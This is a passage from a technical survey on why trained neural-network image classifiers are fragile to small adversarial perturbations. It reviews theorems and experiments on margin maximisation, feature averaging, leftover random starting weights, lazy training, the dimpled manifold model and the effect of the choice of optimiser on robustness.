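Lyu and Li tracked a smoothed version of this margin. It never falls once the loss is below the threshold, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. Since the margin has a finite maximum, the direction can't keep changing quickly, and they showed that any direction it approaches satisfies the KKT conditions. The direction could still circle forever, as it does on an artificial smooth function they built. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for networks made of standard layers by proving that the direction's path has finite length.

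A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Here they require numbers $\lambda_i\ge0$, equal to zero unless example $i$ has a score of exactly 1 after multiplication by its label, such that for every hidden unit

$$w_j=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i v_j s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i v_j s_{ij}.$$

The factor $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ switches unit $j$ on, 0 if it leaves the unit off, and between 0 and 1 if the unit's input is exactly zero. So the incoming weights of each unit are a weighted sum of the training inputs that switch it on, and its bias is the sum of the same coefficients. This form is expected because every gradient step adds a sum of this kind to the weights, and the added part eventually outweighs the initial weights.

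For a linear classifier, the only KKT point is the boundary with the largest margin, but a network can have many KKT points, and some of them don't maximise the margin even locally. The theorem doesn't determine which one gradient flow will reach, so a proof that training ends at a non-robust network has to cover all of them.

Homogeneity excludes skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and biases in the later layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to many networks with these parts, provided training reaches an even smaller loss. Under further technical conditions, the result also covers gradient descent with finite steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two other training algorithms and measures the size of the weights in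 a general norm. A different norm can lead to different KKT points, so the fragility proofs below don't automatically apply to those algorithms.

### A larger margin with a smaller radius

Lyu and Li hoped that this tendency would help robustness. Scale the weights to length 1, and let $\beta$ be the Lipschitz constant of the resulting network. The score at a training point must fall to zero before the answer changes, and it falls at a rate of at most $\beta$, so

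$$\text{robust radius}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma(\theta)}{\beta}.$$

Lyu and Li tested the idea by training a convolutional network without biases on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data, far longer than usual. Between pass 38 and the end, the margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. The network became noticeably more robust to $\ell_2$ changes on both training and test images. However, the margin more than doubled between pass 935 and the end with little or no gain in robustness for some perturbation sizes. They suggest that $\beta$ was changing too.

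$\beta$ can grow faster than the margin. Vardi and colleagues give an easily checked example with 10,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions. Each point has length 100 and lies on its own axis, and half of the points are labelled +1. The example has two networks, both with one hidden unit per training point, and each unit's output weight equals its point's label.

In one network, unit $j$ has incoming weights $2x_j/d$ and bias −1. Its input, including the bias, is +1 at its own training point and −1 at all the others. Each unit's weight vector has length 0.02, so a perturbation shorter than 50 changes that input by less than 1, which is too little to switch off the active unit or switch on any other.

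The other network has incoming weights $x_j/d$ and no biases. It gives every training point the same score as the first network, but at each training point the input to every unit except that point's own is exactly zero. An adversary who moves a point slightly towards all 5,000 points of the opposite class therefore switches on 5,000 opposing units at once. The score reaches zero when the point has moved a distance of 1.41.

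The network without biases has the larger parameter-space margin, because it reaches the same scores with smaller weights. The exact ratio depends on how we divide the weights between the layers, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by some factor and dividing its output weight by that factor doesn't change the function. With the division that makes each network's weights as small as possible, the fragile network's margin is 100 times the robust one's. Almost all the difference comes from the robust network's biases, which are 50 times as large as the weights they accompany.

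So the margin can rise while the radius shrinks. The example doesn't show that training ends at the fragile network, and that network violates the KKT condition on the biases.

### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, every KKT point is fragile. Their training set has $m$ points of length $\sqrt d$ that are almost at right angles to one another. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the theorem requires

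$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

A network with one unit per point, like the robust one above, fits these data with a radius proportional to $\sqrt d$. That is the best possible order of magnitude, since the points themselves are only about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. But in every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, a single vector

$$z=\eta\,(y_1x_1+\dots+y_mx_m)$$

changes the answer on the whole training set, if one subtracts it from the points labelled +1 and adds it to those labelled −1. When both classes have a fixed share of the points, its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. For $m$ proportional to $d$ and inner products that stay bounded, a perturbation of constant length is enough, however large $d$ becomes.

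The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights from which gradient flow reaches a small enough loss. But it requires fewer training points than the input dimension $d$, and if the points lie in random directions, there can be at most about $\sqrt d/\log d$ of them.

Experiments suggest that this restriction comes from the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to $d^{1.5}$ points, until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. A vector of the same form, far shorter than $\sqrt d$, changed the network's answer on every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest, which included at least 92% of the examples in every setting they tried. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

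The labels in these experiments were random, so no network could have predicted the labels of new points. The theorem likewise covers robustness only at the training points, so it compares two ways of memorising a dataset.

### Clusters and new examples

Frei and colleagues removed this weakness by replacing each training point with a cluster. The $k$ clusters have centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of length $\sqrt d$, and each cluster has a label. An example is a random centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in every coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, but a cluster can contain many similar examples. About $k\ln^2 d$ training examples are enough, which is little more than it takes to draw at least one example from every cluster.

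The robust network has one unit per cluster, with incoming weights $4\mu_q/d$, bias −2 and an output weight equal to the cluster's label. On a typical new example, only the unit for that example's cluster is active, and changing the predicted label takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

Every KKT point also classifies new examples almost perfectly, but for each one, some multiple of $y_1\mu_1+\dots+y_k\mu_k$ changes the answer on almost every new example. This perturbation has length at most order $\sqrt{d/k}$ when both labels are common. The bound doesn't depend on width, so a network with far more parameters than the law of robustness requires is just as fragile. The perturbation's direction depends only on the clusters, so it transfers between separately trained networks of different widths.

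A linear classifier shows where the factor $\sqrt k$ comes from. If its weights are the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by $d$, an example from any cluster has a score approximately equal to its label. Only one of the $k$ terms contributes much to that score, but the adversary can use all $k$. A step spread evenly over the $k$ directions lowers the score $\sqrt k$ times as much as a step of the same length along one of them.

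The proof shows that a ReLU network at a KKT point has the same weakness, even though it isn't linear. The network must give each cluster labelled +1 a score of at least 1. Because the clusters are nearly orthogonal, most of this score must come from the component of the positive units' weights along that cluster's centre. Together, the positive units' weights therefore have a sizeable component along every positive centre, and the negative units' weights have one along every negative centre. Moving an input away from all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones thus lowers the positive units' combined activation and raises that of the negative units.

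The attack could still fail if the negative units' inputs were far below zero, as they are in the robust network, because a small perturbation would not switch them on. The condition on the biases prevents this. A unit's bias is the sum of the same coefficients that make up its weights, but in the weights' contribution to the unit's input, each coefficient is multiplied by an inner product, which is about $d$ for points in the same cluster. The biases are therefore too small to keep a unit's input far below zero, and a small first step is enough to switch on the negative units.

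The robust network violates this condition. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and there is no noise, a unit with incoming weights $4\mu_q/d$ must have a bias of $+4/d$ at a KKT point. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.0004, whereas the robust network's bias is −2.

Starting at the robust network therefore doesn't keep it robust in the long run. The theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky holds for any starting point with a small enough loss, so gradient flow that starts at a scaled-up copy of the robust network must eventually move to a fragile one. Frei and colleagues don't estimate how long this takes. Gilmer and colleagues similarly saw training on the two spheres move a network away from a perfect solution.

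The assumptions are demanding at realistic sizes. With $p$ now the largest inner product between two centres, Frei and colleagues require

$$k\left(p+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\right)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

For 100 orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, this condition allows noise of at most 0.0024 per coordinate, or about 0.24 in total length, while the centres have length 100. With $\sigma=1$, the same 100 clusters would need more than eight billion dimensions. The condition also implies that a linear classifier can separate the two classes, which it cannot do for most photographs. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including ones that no linear classifier can separate.

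### An example with 100 clusters

In one example, the data are 100 orthogonal centres of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with 50 in each class and no noise. Centres in opposite classes are 141 apart, so no classifier can have a robust radius above 70.7 at every centre.

A classifier that averages has one unit per class. Its positive unit has the sum of the 50 positive centres, divided by $d$, as its incoming weights, and its negative unit has the same for the negative centres. At a positive centre $\mu$ the positive unit outputs $\mu\cdot\mu/d=1$ and the negative unit outputs 0. When the adversary moves against all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones, the score falls at a rate of

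$$\frac{\sqrt{100}\times100}{10{,}000}=0.1$$

per unit of distance. It reaches zero at a distance of 10.

In the robust network, the unit for the example's own cluster has an input of $4-2=2$, and every other unit has an input of −2. Each unit's incoming weights have length 0.04. A perturbation must therefore have length at least $2/0.04=50$ to switch off the correct unit or switch on a wrong one, so no shorter perturbation can bring the score to zero.

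The table also includes a network with one unit per cluster, incoming weights $\mu_q/d$ and no biases. The margins are again calculated using the best division of weights between layers.

| Network | Hidden units | Parameter-space margin | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaging unit per class | 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| One unit per cluster, no bias | 100 | 0.5 | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, bias −2 | 100 | 0.005 | 50 |

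The most robust network has the smallest margin, about 700 times smaller than the averaging network's. Combining clusters in one unit takes less total weight than giving each its own unit, because the length of a sum of orthogonal vectors grows slowly. The sum of 50 centres is about 7 times as long as one centre, while 50 separate units need 50 times the total weight of one. Separate units alone also add little robustness, because without negative biases an adversary can still activate all 50 opposing units with a tiny perturbation.

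Gradient flow can end very close to the averaging network. With two hidden units, one solution to the KKT conditions for these 100 data points is the averaging network with slight corrections, in which the bias supplies about 0.5% of the score. Its radius is still 10. Wider networks have other KKT points, but all of them also have a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is 10 here, because the data points satisfy the conditions of both theorems (with Frei and colleagues' result taken in the limit of no noise). The theorems' constants are looser than those in this example, so they don't guarantee that a perturbation of exactly 10 is enough.

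Averaging reduces robustness when each class has many clusters that the labels don't distinguish, but it isn't always harmful. In this geometry its radius is $100/\sqrt k$ for $k$ clusters, so with two clusters it is 70.7, the largest possible. In the two-unit network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the only solution to the KKT conditions, apart from scaling, is the robust one.

### Averaging after a finite time

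The KKT theorem describes a limit that training approaches very slowly, so a network trained for an ordinary length of time could be far from any KKT point. Connecting the theory to such networks requires tracking how the weights change during training.

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) compares two classifiers for data in $k$ orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1. An averaging classifier fails at a perturbation radius of about $1/\sqrt k$, while one that responds to each cluster separately fails at about $\sqrt2/2$, whatever the number of clusters. The paper conjectures that gradient flow from very small random weights takes a wide ReLU network to the averaging classifier, although a different activation function can change the outcome.

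Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of the conjecture for gradient descent with finite steps. Their clusters are exactly orthogonal, with centres of length $\sqrt d$ and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The number of hidden units is proportional to $k$, half of them have a fixed positive output weight and half a fixed negative one, and training changes only the incoming weights and biases. After a number of steps of order $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, the incoming weights of every positive unit are close to

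$$\lambda\sum_{q\,\text{positive}}\frac{\mu_q}{d}$$

with the same $\lambda$ for all units, and the negative units have the corresponding sum for their own class. The network then classifies almost every new example correctly, but an attack of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ leaves it with almost no robust accuracy.

The gradient shows why the units average. When the loss is logistic, the step for a positive unit is proportional to

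$$\sum_{i\,\text{on}}\frac{y_i\,x_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where the sum runs over the examples that switch the unit on and $m_i$ is the score of example $i$ multiplied by its label. With tiny starting weights every $m_i$ is close to zero, so each of these examples has the same weight in the sum. Since the noise is about as long as the centres, every cluster has some examples that switch a given unit on. The unit therefore moves towards all the positive clusters together, and nothing in the labels separates one positive cluster from another. If one cluster's scores fall behind, its examples get more weight in later steps, which keeps the average even.

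This result is stronger than the KKT results because it applies long before the limit and doesn't assume that training has already classified every example correctly. But it is narrower in other ways, because it requires fixed output weights, very small starting weights, and a dimension at least of order $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters is ten billion times an unspecified constant.

Li and colleagues also found averaging in much smaller problems. They trained a ten-unit network on 1,000 synthetic examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. After 100 steps, each unit's weights were aligned about equally with all five cluster centres of its own class and much less with the other five.

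For a test on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They took a deep network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new layers. They treated the average internal representation of each original class as a cluster centre. The new units again aligned about equally with all five classes in their group. This is good evidence that the last layers average when the labels are coarse, but weaker evidence about whole networks, because the earlier layers had probably already sorted the photographs into ten clusters.

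Li and colleagues also trained deep networks from scratch to tell odd from even MNIST digits and to separate the two CIFAR-10 groups. These networks were less robust to $\ell_2$ attacks than networks trained with all ten labels, as one would expect if the two-label networks average. But the comparison didn't measure averaging in them, and more detailed labels could improve robustness for other reasons.

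None of these proofs covers an ordinary deep image classifier. They assume two-layer networks and nearly orthogonal clusters, whereas raw photographs tend to have large inner products with each other because pixel values are never negative. The finite-time proof also assumes tiny starting weights, so it omits a possible source of fragility. Standard starting weights are larger, and training can leave part of them in place, as it did in the two-point example.

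## How much vulnerability is left over from the random starting weights?

In the two-point example, the classifier was fragile because training never corrected a large starting weight. Deep networks also start from random weights, and several theorems show that most untrained networks are fragile at almost every input. It is harder to find out how much of this fragility remains after training.

### Why an untrained network is fragile

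Consider a two-layer ReLU network with $k$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is +1 or −1 at random and each coordinate of $w_j$ is an independent normal number with variance $1/d$. Let the input have length $\sqrt d$, so that a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. Each $w_j\cdot x$ is then a standard normal number. Because of the random signs $a_j$, the units' outputs mostly cancel, and the score has a standard deviation of about 0.71 however wide the network is.

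The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the sum of $a_jw_j$ over the active units, divided by $\sqrt k$. About half the units are active and each $w_j$ has length about 1, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.

If the gradient stays roughly constant, the distance to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient. For about 95% of random networks this ratio is below 2, so a change of length 2 along the gradient is usually enough to reverse the answer. A CIFAR-10 image scaled in this way is much longer, with length $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. A random change of length 2 typically moves the score by only 0.03.

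The gradient stays roughly constant over such short steps. With a smooth activation function, it changes at a rate of order $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. With ReLU, it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but a step of length 1 at right angles to the image switches only about 0.6% of the units.

Near-linearity makes the decision boundary easy to find, but Tanay and Griffin showed that it doesn't by itself put the boundary close to the image. A linear classifier whose weights pointed along the image would have a robust radius of 55 at that image. The random network is fragile because its weights are unrelated to the image, and in high dimension a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Training changes this relation between weights and data, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to trained networks.

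### Theorems about random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for most random ReLU networks, gradient flow on a $d$-dimensional input $x$ changes the network's answer within a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. They assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Unlike the concentration theorems, their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists, so the fragility comes from the network's weights and not from the data.

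In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that one gradient step is enough and that two-layer networks don't need to be narrow. For smooth activations, their proof covers widths up to nearly exponential in $d$. For ReLU, it covers widths from slightly more than $d$ up to about $e^{d^{0.24}}$. They also noted that in the ReLU case the direction $a_1w_1+\dots+a_kw_k$ would work as well as the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same perturbation can fool the network on many inputs.

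Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then proved the result for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that the width of the narrowest layer exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the width of the widest. Some limit on depth is necessary because, if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same answer.

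*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function whose derivative doesn't grow too fast. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input, but this proof needs that only along the gradient. Montanari and Wu also point out that very deep networks are an unusual exception. If a deep network gives each answer on a fixed share of a concentrated input distribution, concentration of measure guarantees that most inputs are near the boundary, although a single gradient step may not find it.

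These four papers concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image. In 2025 Daniely proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth have adversarial examples at any width. If all the activation functions are odd, like the hyperbolic tangent, only the first layer has to be convolutional and random, and the network can have any depth. The proof rotates the first layer's random weights instead of following the gradient, so it shows that adversarial examples exist but doesn't give a way to find them.

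Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that one gradient step finds adversarial perturbations in most convolutional networks with random weights. The perturbations are of order $\|x\|/\sqrt N$, essentially the smallest possible, where $N$ is the number of values in the input $x$. The theorem requires smooth activations, constant depth and a limit on how much the layers widen.

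Daniely's ReLU theorem and the theorem of Daniely and Mehalel both assume that the number of values at each position grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the image size. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, so neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for an ordinary network that takes raw photographs.

### When training barely moves the weights

Daniely and Schacham also tested trained networks. They scaled MNIST images to length 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The random-network theorems predict distances on this scale, but a trained network could have a boundary that close for other reasons. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai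 and Vardi object that trained networks are clearly not random and need not share the properties of random ones.

The objection is weaker for networks whose weights hardly change during training. In a very wide network, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score, so training can fit the data while every unit stays close to its starting weights. Theorists call this the lazy regime. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines it for a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ units as the regime in which no unit's weight vector moves farther than $C_0/\sqrt m$, where $C_0$ is a constant. The inputs have length 1, and the starting weight vectors have length about $\sqrt d$.

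The $m$ changes can together move the score by up to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot m\cdot\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m}=C_0,$$

which can be enough to correct a wrong answer. The gradient with respect to the input starts with a length of order $\sqrt d$. If the same units stay active, training can change it by at most $C_0$ as well, and only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units can switch on or off. The gradient therefore stays long while the score stays of constant size, and a step of order $1/\sqrt d$ still changes the answer.

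Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the starting weights, every network that stays close enough to them to be in the lazy regime has a robust error of at least 90% at a budget of this order. The result holds for any distribution of inputs of length 1. It also holds for any training method, including adversarial training, because it covers every network that close to the starting weights.

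The proof requires the width $m$ to be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the lower limit is almost nine million units and the upper limit is about 140 times the unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the input would need about three million dimensions before any width could satisfy both conditions.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in much smaller networks. They trained networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. In one experiment, they adversarially trained networks with 1,000 hidden units and kept each weight vector within 0.32 of its starting point, about 1% of its starting length in 784 dimensions. Robust accuracy fell to zero when the allowed perturbation was slightly larger than $5/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For 784 pixels,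 $5/\sqrt d$ is 18% of the image's length.

They then kept the images at 784 pixels and the budget at 20% of their length, and varied how far the weights could move. Networks trained adversarially within a radius below $25/\sqrt m$ quickly lost all their robust accuracy, but those trained with a radius just above it withstood every attack. With 1,000 units this radius is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's starting length. So on this easy task, a small change to the weights is enough to remove the fragility of the random start. Adversarial training explicitly optimizes for such changes, whereas the ordinary training objective doesn't directly reward them.

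### Directions the data never enter

Some starting weights may stay the same however long training lasts. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks without biases, trained on data that lie in a linear subspace. Gradient steps only add weighted sums of training inputs to a unit's incoming weights, so the weights keep their random starting values in any direction where the inputs have no component. Their setup is like the two-point example, but with many hidden units and many unused directions.

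Suppose the data occupy $d-\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions, leaving $\ell$ unused. Melamed and colleagues gave the starting weights a variance of $1/d$ per coordinate, fixed the output weights at $\pm1/\sqrt m$ and trained only the first layer. They proved that at any point $x$ in the subspace, with high probability,

$$\text{length of the gradient outside the subspace}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}},$$

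where $k$ is the number of units active at $x$. For MNIST images restricted to 32 of their 784 dimensions, with half the units active, the bound is 0.49. It doesn't depend on the labels, the number of examples or the length of training.

A long gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may change along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation. It takes the part of each unit's weights that lies outside the subspace, adds these parts for units with negative output weights and subtracts them for units with positive ones. When $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, these random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step in this direction raises the input of every negative unit without raising that of any positive unit. For a point with a positive score, the perturbation that changes the answer has length at most

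$$8\sqrt2\;f(x)\;\frac{m}{k_-}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k_-$ is the number of active negative units. Reversing the direction works for negative scores. The perturbation moves the input away from the data of both classes, so nothing about it resembles the other class.

The theorem requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most three hidden units in 784 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute this limit to their proof technique. The bound also grows with the score, but they argue that training effectively stops once the lowest score reaches about $\log^2d$, which is tiny compared with the input length $\sqrt d$ when $d$ is very large. In 784 dimensions, however, $\log^2d$ is 44 and $\sqrt d$ is 28, so this estimate doesn't guarantee a small perturbation.

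Since the unused weights keep their starting values, smaller starting values give a smaller gradient outside the subspace. If their standard deviation is $\beta$, the gradient there is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Reducing $\beta$ from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$, a factor of about 40 in 784 dimensions, lowers this bound to at most $1/\sqrt d$. If the gradient stays that small, bringing a score of 1 to 0 takes a perturbation about as long as the input.

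The second remedy is $\ell_2$ regularisation, which adds $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Each step multiplies the unused weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size, while the data still update the other weights. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, shrinking the unused weights by a factor of 40 takes about 74,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, which their theorems don't cover. They used MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace and random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, both in a space of 784 dimensions. After training the networks, they attacked 200 points from each dataset with projected gradient descent. Networks whose first-layer weights started smaller withstood larger perturbations, both when the attack had to stay outside the subspace and when it could go anywhere. When the attack had to stay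 inside the subspace, the size of the starting weights made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that starting weights cause fragility, because the experiment varied them while keeping the data and architecture the same. But real images don't lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions contain 95% of the variance of MNIST, and 216 contain 95% for CIFAR-10. The images still vary a little in the other directions, with an average standard deviation about nine times smaller for MNIST and sixteen times smaller for CIFAR-10. Since updates are sums of inputs, training does change the weights in these directions, but more slowly. The starting weights there could therefore last through much of training without being permanent.

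### Tilted boundaries and dimples

A boundary that passes close to the data because of leftover weights has the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, toward directions in which the data hardly vary. They also describe how training itself can produce this tilt. With little regularisation, a linear classifier overfits by using low-variance directions to fit the training examples, which tilts its boundary. With very strong regularisation, it approaches the classifier that picks the class with the nearest average image, and adversarial examples are weakest.

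Regularisation can therefore reduce both the tilt left by the starting weights and the tilt from overfitting, so we can't tell from a gain in robustness which was present. Using smaller starting weights is a more specific test for the tilt they leave, although it can also change what the network learns inside the subspace.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training brings the decision boundary close to the data even when the data lie on a curved surface. Suppose images of cats and of guacamole lie mixed together on a thin sheet in a larger space, and the random initial boundary passes above part of the sheet. Every image below the boundary gets the same label, so one of the two classes is misclassified there. Training pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified images, and pushes it up where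 it starts below the sheet. By the end of this first phase, which is usually fast, the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet. In the slower second phase, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

If the score changes quickly perpendicular to the sheet, the network can separate neighbouring images with shallow dimples, which bend the boundary less. The same steep change puts the boundary very close to every image. The model also explains why adversarial perturbations look like noise instead of like the other class. The perturbations run perpendicular to the sheet, whereas turning an image of a cat into one of guacamole requires a long move along it. The regions the network labels "cat" and "guacamole" extend far above and below the sheet, where images look like neither.

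Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a two-layer network trained on points along a line in the plane, and again on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. They argue that networks develop large perpendicular gradients because these make training easier. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, however, the network can't develop them, because the perpendicular weights never change and the output weights are fixed. Its large gradients are left over from the random starting weights. If the data lie on a curved surface, or on a flat one that doesn't pass through the origin, the inputs do have perpendicular components, and training could make the gradients larger. Melamed and colleagues leave the general case of curved surfaces as an open problem.

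The tilting and dimple accounts also imply different effects of adversarial training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, while Shamir and colleagues expect it mainly to deepen the dimples and leave the boundary close to the sheet elsewhere.

### On and off the data manifold

If leftover weights or dimples explain most vulnerability, ordinary adversarial examples should lie off the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which natural inputs are thought to lie. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on handwritten characters, clothing, faces and a synthetic dataset called FONTS. They made FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold exactly.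 For each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, they trained five convolutional networks from different random starting weights.

They attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how far a FONTS adversarial example was from the manifold, they searched for the closest transformed letter with the same class and typeface. For handwritten characters, whose manifold is unknown, they used the flat surface through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours in its place.

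On FONTS, the point on the manifold closest to an adversarial example was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. The result was similar for 3,837 adversarial examples of handwritten characters.

This agrees with the off-manifold accounts but supports them only weakly, because in 784 dimensions almost any direction unrelated to the data is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. Removing the part of a random perturbation that lies along a 50-dimensional manifold would leave about 97% of its length. A stronger test would compare attacks restricted to on-manifold directions with attacks restricted to off-manifold ones, as Melamed and colleagues did for data in a subspace.

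Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. For FONTS, the attack changed a letter's position, shear, scale and rotation instead of its pixels. For the other datasets, they trained a separate image generator for each class and changed the generator's input by up to 0.3 per coordinate. Because each generator had learned only one class, its output should keep the correct label. They attacked 2,500 test images and found on-manifold adversarial examples in every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The generators only approximate the real manifold, so some of these images may lie slightly off it.

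Unused directions can't explain these errors, or those Gilmer and colleagues found by searching along a sphere. Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and found that training on them improved accuracy on new images. They also found that more training data improved a given network's accuracy without making it less robust to ordinary adversarial examples. This suggests that on-manifold errors and off-manifold vulnerability have at least partly different causes.

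Leftover weights also can't explain why adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random starts have unrelated weights in directions that the data never enter. With 752 unused dimensions, a perturbation built from the first network's unused weights is little more than random noise to the second, changing its score about 27 times less than an equally long perturbation built for it. Patterns that both networks learn from the data could explain the transfer, as the cluster centres do in the data of Frei and colleagues.

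## Can ordinary training be changed so that it finds the robust classifier?

If training produces a fragile classifier when a robust one is available, changing the training procedure should change the robustness, even without perturbed inputs in the training data. In experiments by Melamed and colleagues, smaller starting weights increased robustness. Researchers have also changed the optimiser, the activation function, the labels, the learning rule and the length of training. Several of these changes alter the loss or the network too, which makes it harder to attribute any gain in robustness to the algorithm.

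### Optimisers for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x$, the best attack depends on the norm that limits it. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the adversary lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the robust radius is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_1$. The divisor becomes the length $\|w\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget, and the largest absolute weight $\|w\|_\infty$ under an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The most robust classifier on a training set has the smallest divisor among those that give every point a score of at least 1 after multiplication by its label.

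In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined this fact with a theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues about steepest descent. At each step, steepest descent makes the change to the weights that lowers the loss most for its size. If size is measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, this is gradient descent. With the $\ell_1$ norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient.

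For infinitely small steps and the exponential loss, where $L$ is the mean of $e^{-m_i}$, the argument is short. Among all weights of norm 1, let $w^*$ be those with the largest minimum score, and call that minimum $\gamma$. Adding $s\,w^*$ to the current weights raises every $m_i$ by at least $\gamma s$, so it lowers $\ln L$ by at least $\gamma s$. A steepest step of the same size does at least as well. After the weights have travelled a total distance $S$,

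$$L\le L_0e^{-\gamma S},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m_i\ge\gamma S-\ln(nL_0)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The norm of the weights is at most $S$ plus its starting value, so as $S$ grows, the smallest ratio $m_i/\|w\|$ approaches $\gamma$, the best possible value. Gradient descent therefore converges to the classifier most robust to $\ell_2$ changes, coordinate descent to the one most robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes, and sign descent to the one most robust to $\ell_1$ changes.

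The differences can be large. For example, suppose an input labeled +1 has 101 coordinates, the first equal to 3 and the rest equal to 1. Its mirror image is labeled −1, and all the weights start at zero.

| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | $\ell_\infty$ radius | $\ell_2$ radius | $\ell_1$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
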